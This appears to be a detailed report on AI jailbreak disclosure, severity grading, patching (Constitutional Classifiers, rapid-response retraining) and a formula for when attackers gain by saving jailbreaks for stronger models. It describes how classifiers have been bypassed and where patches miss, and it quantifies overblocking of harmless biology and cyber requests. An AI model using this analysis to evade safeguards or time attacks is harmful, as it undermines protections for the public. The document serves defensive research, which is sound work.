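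The proposal includes little discussion of its drawbacks. A clearing house would hold one of the world's best collections of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for spies and thieves. Developers would pay for the bounties and help write the rubric, so they would keep some influence over the grades. A fixed embargo also suits software flaws better than jailbreaks, because someone has to decide when a partial fix for a jailbreak is good enough to allow publication.

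Parts of this system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement. The agreement connects companies only with each other, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak still needs one of them to accept the report first.

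FLARE-AI is meant for that outside finder. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released the open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process, so people can report them without waiting for a new institution. It still depends on developers choosing to respond. A company that ignores its own safety inbox could ignore CERT/CC too, though CERT/CC would know that it had.

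In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to publish its rubric and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include those decisions in its published statistics.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft rubric for cyber jailbreaks that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

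| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
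| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks but takes a very patient prompter to operate scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

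The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding may look odd, because the risk expression at the start multiplies its terms. But if each extra point makes a jailbreak a fixed number of times worse, adding points does the same job as multiplying:

**severity ∝ k^(capability gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)**

With k = 3, for instance, a jailbreak that scores two points more in total is nine times as severe. Adding the scores only works if a point means about the same on every axis. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and another with 1, 1, 2 and 2 both total 6, although the first gives a skilled attacker a powerful new ability and the second gives a small advantage to a lot of people. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so it doesn't assume that the two are exactly equal, but both get the same provisional level.

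If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The "Do Anything Now" prompt for early ChatGPT shows why. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the prompt as universal because people could attach it to almost any request. It was also public and easy to use, so it would score high on three axes. But if attackers could learn nothing from the model that they couldn't find with a search engine, the prompt would add little risk despite those scores.

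A grader can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single exceptionally dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used logging software, shows how the axes work together. In December 2021, a jailbreak that found this flaw would have scored high for capability gain. It would have scored zero for breadth if the technique worked only on that flaw, and higher if it also found others. Its remaining scores would have depended on how hard the technique was to use and to obtain.

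The sum could therefore have been fairly low for a jailbreak that exposed one of the worst software flaws in years. But the grader has discretion to raise a grade, and one of the listed reasons for doing so is a new and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

Scanners can now find the flaw too, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is CJS-0. The jailbreak might also be public by now, and therefore easier to obtain, but the grader stops before scoring that.

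Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. The model's classifiers are meant to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Finding the rest counts as low-risk, although the safety margin still blocks much of that work. A task can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk as other models improve, and a jailbreak that unlocks it then becomes unimportant even if no one has fixed it.

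### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a shared framework for grading jailbreaks. Kumari reports that the members want a common way to measure attempts to get past cyber safeguards and to identify the weaknesses that most need attention. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The framework grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment on axes that run from 0 to 3, and it uses a baseline that moves as other tools improve. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21.

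Capability gain goes up to 4 on Anthropic's draft scale, so a 3 is the second-highest score there but the top score on the other scale. A quoted score is ambiguous unless the scale is named. Fewer steps should make it easier for two graders to agree, but each step covers a wider range. On the shorter scale, a 3 might have to include both a jailbreak that saves an expert a week and one that does something no expert could do.

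The Forum's version has a better chance of becoming a standard because the main competitors belong to the Forum. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a jailbreak that one developer currently treats as top severity may be of little concern to another. A shared scale should reduce such differences, at least for cyber jailbreaks.

It doesn't make the grading independent, since the companies would still write the scale for their own products. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* had already criticized the July draft for this. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* favors moving the work to a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the recommendation. Anthropic, Google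 and Microsoft also have representatives in the project, but so do US government agencies and a large bank, which would make it harder for developers to set the terms alone.

### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain matters most to the grade and is the easiest score to dispute, because it depends on what the grader counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might need a common approach across the industry. Updating the baseline as existing tools change keeps a grade realistic, but someone still has to choose the tools and run the comparison.

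So far, the developer has done the grading. When Anthropic tested the jailbreak behind the US order against Fable 5, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The capability gain would be at or near zero on the draft scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Kimi's weights are public, so anyone with the original report could check that part of the comparison without a company's permission.

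Five of the eight models were Anthropic's. If a company's older models count as existing tools, the company can justify a lower severity grade for a jailbreak of its latest model by pointing to products it released with safeguards it chose. Competitors' models and public software are a fairer baseline.

Competitors' models are harder to account for, because graders must decide whether to count what those models do with their safeguards working or what they do once jailbroken. FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the components of some successful attacks took about 15 minutes to find with a search engine. An attacker would count Grok as an available tool. If graders do the same, the least protected capable model sets the baseline for everyone, and a jailbreak of a better-protected model looks less serious.

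This can leave a shared weakness out of the grades. Suppose one jailbreak works on three companies' equally capable models. An attacker can do 90 units of harm with any of the three and 10 with the next-best tool. Fixing only one model prevents no harm because the attacker can use another, so each company can truthfully report a capability gain of zero. But if all three fixed their models, harm would fall from 90 units to 10.

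Graders could avoid this by scoring such a jailbreak twice, comparing it first with everything an attacker can use now and then with what would remain if every affected company fixed it. A developer could use the first score to judge how much its own fix would achieve, and a clearing house or government could use the second to decide whether to organise a joint fix. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a bounty programme's scoring system, which takes a step in this direction by counting the developers and models that a jailbreak affects.

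Open-weight models will also keep lowering scores. Given AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, a cyber jailbreak that gave attackers a large advantage in July could give them none by the following February. The lower score would be accurate, since attackers would have a free alternative, but it would not reflect any change in the developer's safeguards. Scores can also rise again. If a jailbreak scores zero only because a rival's hosted model is just as easy to exploit, it becomes more serious when the rival fixes that model. Every grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools compared.

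### What a low grade can hide

People in software security have already learned not to rely on severity alone. CVSS severity scores do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using these scores to set deadlines for federal agencies. CISA now uses a decision framework that draws on more information. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days.

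Anthropic's axes cover the harm a jailbreak could enable and how easily people could use it, but they too leave out how many people are trying to use it. Developers could partly fill this gap by searching their own logs for the technique after someone reports it.

The grade also leaves out what the model is connected to. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in the agent, so a business that uses the model has to adjust the developer's grade for its own situation. The writer expects most businesses won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

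The discoverability score in Anthropic's draft scale can make a jailbreak look safer than it is. A technique can score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, but that does little to protect it if others could easily find it, for example with a random search that takes little compute. If bounties depend on this scale, they would also pay less to finders who keep a jailbreak confidential than to those who had already posted it online. A better score would estimate how long a competent person who hadn't been told about the jailbreak would need to find it.

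The rule that stops grading at zero capability gain also loses information about techniques that may work on later models capable of much more harm. Suppose someone finds an easy, broad jailbreak for a weak model. It gets CJS-0, and nobody scores the other three axes. If the company then releases a far more capable model with similar safeguards, the jailbreak could be critical on the first day, but the old record would contain only a zero. Scoring all four axes every time would take little extra work and would give the developer a list of broad, easy techniques to try on each new model before release.

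## How jailbreaks are patched, and what patches miss

After a developer accepts and grades a jailbreak report, it has to stop the jailbreak from working. OpenAI describes its routine for GPT-5.6 as reproduce, mitigate and retest. In practice the cycle has more steps, and a mistake at any of them can leave a developer believing it has fixed a jailbreak that still works.

### The patch cycle

Staff first have to reproduce the jailbreak. They run the reported prompt many times and record how often it succeeds. They also need to run it on the system customers use, with the same classifiers and settings, or they may fix a different system.

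A classifier trained on a single jailbreak prompt could learn to recognise its exact wording and little else, so staff have another language model write hundreds of variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. They mix these with harmless prompts, then use them to retrain a classifier or to train the jailbroken model to refuse the harmful ones. A developer can also add a separate classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 after a report from Amazon.

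Testing has to cover both the attacks the patched system misses and the harmless requests it blocks. Any classifier will catch more attacks if it blocks more of everything, so a fair test holds the share of harmless requests blocked constant and compares how many attacks get through. A developer can measure that share by running the new classifier on live traffic without blocking anything and counting what it would have blocked. Developers also test safeguards one at a time to locate weaknesses, and then together because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, safeguards that work alone can fail in combination.

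*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early test at Anthropic in which one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this error.

After deployment, the developer searches its logs for the old technique and new versions of it. OpenAI also plans to keep attacking GPT-5.6 with automated tools while the model is in use, and has a rapid response team to handle any problems found.

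### What takes hours and what needs a new model

The speed of a fix depends on which part of the system has to change. The times below are rough.

| Change | Time | What it usually stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an account, or block an exact pattern of text | Hours | One user or one wording |
| Retrain a classifier on variants of an attack | Hours to days | One technique and its close relatives |
| Rewrite the rules behind a classifier and retrain it | Weeks | Many techniques within one subject |
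| Filter the training data | A new model | Some of the underlying knowledge |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. This is the fastest published fix, but it is not typical. The attack, which worked about half the time, combined a hijacking of the agent with ordinary software flaws. OpenAI could probably stop the attack by repairing the software, which is much easier than changing what a model will answer.

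One of the slowest fixes is to make a model know less about a subject, which requires filtering the training data and training again. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model exist, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that someone may be able to restore it with modest effort. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to have no near-term fix because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. The developer can then tighten the classifiers and watch accounts more closely until a better model is ready.

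### Blocking a technique or a class of techniques

A filter that looks for one phrase misses the same trick worded differently. A better patch stops every prompt that relies on the trick, including those nobody has written yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how close a developer could get to this from a single example.

Peng and colleagues took six published jailbreak methods and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful requests. The team used these imitations to build five kinds of defence around three models, including GPT-4o. They tested each defence on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions that the defender had not seen.

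The best defence was a small classifier retrained on the imitations. Of every 1,000 attacks that used to work, about 4 using the original methods and about 64 using altered ones still did. The same retraining without any imitations left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of attack, which fell to about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per method.

Another of the five defences used a language model to write text patterns to search for. After one example, it also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. A developer who tested only the original attacks would have thought both defences worked well.

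These results come from 2024 models and attacks that Peng and colleagues prepared in advance. A real attacker would keep changing the prompt until it got past the new classifier, and might learn how the retraining worked and exploit that. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks soon after they happened. Peng and colleagues add that a fast response is little use if one harmful answer can cause great damage, since the first user of the jailbreak already has that answer.

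### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's next project tried to cover a whole subject before any attack arrived. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what they should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate a large set of training examples, which the team then translated, reworded and disguised. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The developer can respond to a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

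The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and any classifier that blocks that much would be hard to jailbreak.

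An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons requests, was practical to use. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and used 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the paid testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence of security did not come from the version with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic later disclosed that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak for this generation of classifiers.

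Further attacks showed that the first generation had a structural weakness. One classifier read the prompt and the other read only the answer, so an attacker could make the prompt and answer each look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange. This cut serious weaknesses per attempt by more than half but needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

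They offset the extra computing by first screening all traffic with a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. This two-stage system needs about one-fortieth of the computing of the single large classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
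|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of automated attempts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | People found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more of all traffic | 0.05% of all traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. The fall in refusals was smaller than it looks, because the copy of the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and refusals fell by about a third from that rate.

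The security result also rests on a single event. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one attack that got it to answer more than five of eight target questions, and none that got it to answer all eight. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four such attacks on average in the same number of attempts. If the new system were just as easy to break, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so it is probably harder to break, but the test is not conclusive. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

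### The safety margin and the people it blocks

A developer unsure where harmless requests end can widen the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, the margin can catch tests of encryption protocols and sometimes even ordinary debugging.

A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000 requests. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 0.5%, or about 50,000.

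| Margin | Harmful requests caught each day | Harmless requests blocked each day | Users wrongly blocked at least once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 5,000 | 7%, or about 144,000 |
| Wide | 99 | 50,000 | 53%, or about 1.06 million |

The wide margin stops four more harmful requests a day but also blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be justified if the four requests concern a pathogen, but it is far too many if they concern phishing emails, which any other model would write.

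Blocks fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, but the last column assumes that every user is equally likely to trigger the classifier. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. So fewer people than the table suggests would ever see a block, but a toxicologist might see several a day and give up on the model, even if the overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

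Patching tends to increase false positives, at least for a while. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company refined some of Fable 5's classifiers to respond to new threats. Those classifiers limited help with developing AI models, and Anthropic had just agreed to make the limits visible to users. Visibility matters for patching too, because people can't report a wrongful block they don't know about.

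### Relaxing the biology blocks

A developer can also loosen a safeguard once it has a more precise one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms. Anthropic chose this because a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Users whose questions were blocked still got an answer, but from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

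On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work that followed much the same cycle as a patch. Staff rewrote the constitution to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

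Fable 5 now answers questions about lab results and helps clinicians with more of their work. It still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't do much with it unless they get special access. Research in these fields can lead to medicines. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

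Anthropic published the 85% fall in diversions but not how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Some of the fall surely comes from more accurate classification of harmless requests, such as questions about cholesterol. But the company also moved the boundary closer to dual-use work, so attackers now need less disguise to get a dangerous request through. The change was probably right, given how many harmless questions the old classifier blocked. Outsiders would need the miss rates before and after the change to know how much it weakened protection.

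### The GPT-5.5 case

The last step in patching a jailbreak is to confirm that the patch works, preferably with the people who found the jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of how this step can fail even when everyone cooperates.

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks, and it completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The testers developed a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. It got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts as an agent.

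OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave AISI a version to check. That version had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

Other outside red-teamers, in separate campaigns, had also found serious cyber jailbreaks, and the configuration OpenAI launched blocked all the ones OpenAI had verified. That makes it more likely that the safeguards had improved in general, but it doesn't show that they stopped AISI's jailbreak or a close variant of it. The fix may have worked perfectly, or it may have blocked only the prompts in the report.

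Rerunning a known jailbreak takes far less time than finding one, so a second check on a correctly configured version would have been quick. OpenAI did arrange repeated checks for GPT-5.6. Besides AISI's rounds of testing, four private teams attacked the model over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything those teams found before launch.

### Why patches wear out

Even a patch that passes every test becomes less effective over time, because attackers who know about a defence and can keep attacking it have usually found a way past it eventually.

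New models can also bring back vulnerabilities that developers had patched in earlier ones. Probes of a model's internal activity are the clearest case. They rely on patterns that differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each one. Refusal training doesn't carry over reliably either. On a test of severe biological requests, run without the surrounding classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1% between the same two models. OpenAI had adjusted the training to improve both kinds of answer, and it may have given up a little safety for the large gain in usefulness.

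The materials used to make a patch can be reused for later models. Anthropic can train each new classifier with the same constitution and method, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they moved to newer base models. A developer can also keep every jailbreak it has received and test the next model against them before launch. These materials help the next model only if someone repeats the retraining and testing.

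Downloaded copies of open-weight models stay unpatched unless whoever runs them chooses to switch to a safer version.

### When a patch lowers risk

The best measure of a patch is how much harder it makes the next jailbreak. If an expert needs six hours to find the first jailbreak and twenty minutes to adapt it after the fix, the patch has delayed the expert by only twenty minutes. Few developers publish the time needed to adapt a jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report something close to it. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks on the first-generation system. They found only one on the classifier that read the whole exchange, and it took 100 hours. The hours are the testers' own estimates and the sample is small, but the patch seems to have blocked a class of attacks and made the next jailbreak harder to find.

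The fixes to GPT-5.6 seem to redirect attacks rather than stop them, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round despite the changes made between rounds. A criminal without AISI's inside knowledge of the safeguards would probably take longer to find the next one.

A patch can also lower risk without stopping every attack if the attacker has to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues make this argument with a simple model of a long scientific task. Their best tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If building a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting the detailed answer needed for each, they would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because real attackers can retry and a trick that works on one step often works on the next. The argument fails for a universal jailbreak, which is why developers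 put so much effort into stopping those.

Some jailbreaks that survive a patch also make the model less capable. In Anthropic's tests, two attacks that used disguise to get past older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 32% and 49%. A novice who can't spot the errors may get little from such a model. Developers can't rely on this drop in cybersecurity, where AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 didn't seem to reduce the model's skill.

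Patching helps least when an attacker needs only one answer or can get the same help from another model. A fix that arrives a day after the attacker gets the answer is too late, and if another model offers the same help, the fix mainly moves the attack to another company's model. Patching helps most against long projects that depend on the best available model, because each fix interrupts the work and gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker's account.

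## Whether attackers save their best jailbreaks for stronger models

Developers mostly learn about jailbreaks by watching people use them or from reports by people who find them, so they are unlikely to learn about a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret and unused. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled attackers have good reason to hold jailbreaks back, and that developers may therefore overestimate their safeguards.

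Attackers might save a jailbreak because using it makes it easier to discover and patch, while waiting makes it more valuable, since the next AI model can do more. A jailbreak that earns a criminal $100 from today's model might earn $200 from a model released a few months later. But an unused jailbreak can also stop working if the developer improves its classifiers, someone else reports the same trick, or the next model isn't vulnerable to it.

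The essay also describes capable attackers who have not made any jailbreaks yet. They know enough about hacking or building AI agents to make strong jailbreaks, but today's models are too weak to be worth the effort. Patching does little to stop these attackers because developers have no jailbreaks of theirs to patch.

### The timing formula

In the essay's formula for the trade-off, d is the number of months the attacker waits, h is the half-life of an unused jailbreak (the time in which it has a 50% chance of failing), and t is the time in which AI capability doubles.

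**value of waiting = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)**

The value of saving a jailbreak depends on the chance that it will still work later and on how much it would be worth then, compared with using it today. The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds one unit to the jailbreak's worth, taking it from 1 now to 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

The attacker should wait for as long as the value grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of success shrinks. The chance shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h a month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The value grows at a rate of 1/(t + d), which falls as the wait gets longer. Setting the two rates equal gives:

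**best delay = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative**

The essay uses 4.3 months for t, based on data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, if using it now is worth 1 |
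|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting benefits the attacker only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about 3 months (4.3 × 0.693). With a 6-month half-life, the case for waiting is still weak because the attacker gains 22% on average but has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money would probably not wait. With a 12-month half-life, the average gain is 90%, although the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by the time the attacker uses it.

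### What faster patching does

In this formula, faster patching shortens the half-life. Once the half-life is below 3 months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately against today's weaker model rather than saving it. That is usually better for everyone else, because the attack does less damage and leaves a record that the developer can learn from.

However, the formula assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents an older model of the same problem that allows for reuse. It considers when a state should use an exploit, a secret way into an enemy's computers. The model distinguishes persistence, the chance that an unused exploit still works a year later, from stealth, the chance that it still works after being used. High persistence favours waiting, while high stealth favours immediate use because the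 attacker can use the exploit again.

In their example, a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes each year. With persistence at 80% and stealth at 10%, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least 3. If stealth is also 80%, the exploit is just as likely to remain usable whether or not the attacker uses it, so the attacker should use it every year.

The timing formula can take this into account. Suppose that a jailbreak in regular use has a half-life of s months, and that the attacker keeps using it until it fails. It then lasts s/ln 2 months on average, while the AI models go on improving. The total value of starting after d months is proportional to 2^(−d/h) × (1 + (d + s/ln 2)/t), which gives:

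**best delay = (h − s)/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative**

Whether an attacker gains by saving a jailbreak therefore depends on how much sooner it would fail if used. The table shows three invented cases. One unit of value is what the attacker could do in a month with today's model.

| Developer | Half-life unused | Half-life in use | Best delay | Total value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
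| Slow at everything | 12 months | 9 months | About a day | 52 |
| Quick to fix attacks it sees | 12 months | 1 month | 11.6 months | 3.0 |
| Also quick to close gaps nobody has used | 3 months | 1 month | None | 1.9 |

A developer that gets better only at fixing the attacks it sees gives attackers a reason to hoard jailbreaks. It still benefits, because the attacker's total falls by 94%. But this attacker would not appear in its logs for almost a year, and staff could easily take that as proof that the safeguards were holding. To remove the incentive to wait, the developer also has to stop jailbreaks it has never seen. Patches that cover a whole class of attacks, such as the retrained classifier that Peng and colleagues tested, can stop some of these.

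### How fast models improve

Estimates of the doubling time vary with the tasks and the period. METR estimates 89 days if the trend starts in 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's estimate for hacking tasks as 4.7 months, down from 8 months in November 2025. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Waiting pays if the half-life exceeds | Best delay for a 6-month half-life |
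|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 2.0 months | 5.7 months |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.0 months | 4.4 months |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 3.3 months | 4.0 months |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.0 months | 3.0 months |

Progress has probably sped up since METR and AISI made these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If METR's doubling time had shrunk in proportion, it would now be about 2.3 months, and attackers would gain by waiting to use any jailbreak with a half-life above 1.6 months. These figures are rough, because the benchmark scores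 do not measure task length. Newer estimates of task length are also less certain. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The best delay depends more on the half-life than on any of these factors. An error of one month in the doubling time moves the best delay by one month, while the same error in the half-life moves it by 1.4 months. Nobody has measured the half-life of a secret jailbreak, so a guess could be wrong by a year. The essay cites a median survival of about five years for software flaws. With a half-life that long, the formula gives a best delay of almost seven years, which is mainly a reason not to rely on it for such long half-lives.

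### What a stronger model is worth to an attacker

The doubling time comes from tidy test tasks, and practical usefulness may grow more slowly. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Some of the numbers are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates therefore multiplied by 2.0 and 2.7 in seven months, compared with 2.6 under the essay's rule. OpenAI's researchers are not attackers, but the rule looks reasonable over a period that short.

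A jailbreak's value can't keep growing for long on any one task, since a success rate stops at 100%. If the value levels off at twice today's, an attacker gains nothing by waiting more than 4.3 months, however long the jailbreak lasts. For a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life, that limit cuts the best delay from 13 months to 4.3. Today's models are already good enough for phishing, so the value there may have levelled off already, in which case the best delay is zero.

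Value could also grow faster than the essay assumes. If it doubles whenever capability doubles, the second factor becomes 2^(d/t), and the best choice is either to use the jailbreak immediately or to keep waiting. An attacker gains most by using it immediately if its half-life is below 4.3 months, and by waiting for as long as the growth lasts if its half-life is longer. This threshold is higher than the 3 months in the original formula because value that doubles grows more slowly at first. Attackers have the strongest reason to wait when they want a model to do something current models cannot do at all, such as guide a novice through building a weapon, because a jailbreak is worth nothing for that purpose until a capable enough model exists.

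The essay's biggest omission may be the attacker's alternatives. Someone running an ongoing criminal business can use an open-weight model the whole time, so a jailbreak adds only the difference between that model and the best closed one. If open-weight models lag by 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range for hacking, this difference is 5.5/4.3, or about 1.3 units, under the essay's rule. It will still be 1.3 units in a year, because both models improve at the same pace. Saving the jailbreak adds nothing to its value, and it might stop working, so the attacker is better off using it now. AISI also found that the lag had narrowed, which makes waiting even less attractive. For this kind of attacker, saving a jailbreak makes sense only if value grows faster than the essay assumes or if open-weight models are no use for the job.

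### Whether a saved jailbreak still works

A constant half-life is a simplification. The risk of losing a jailbreak is probably concentrated around the launch of new models and safeguards, so an attacker who expects a new classifier next month should use the jailbreak this month. Whether to wait for the next model then depends mainly on whether the jailbreak will transfer to it. If that model is due in six months, a jailbreak that works on it will be worth 2.4 times as much as it is today, by the essay's rule. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of transfer is above 42%.

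The evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer to stronger models is mixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) describes tests of more than 500 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This gives attackers less reason to save a jailbreak that a weaker model helped to write. But the attacking models did not save their attacks for a later target, and a real attacker could also switch to a better attacking model.

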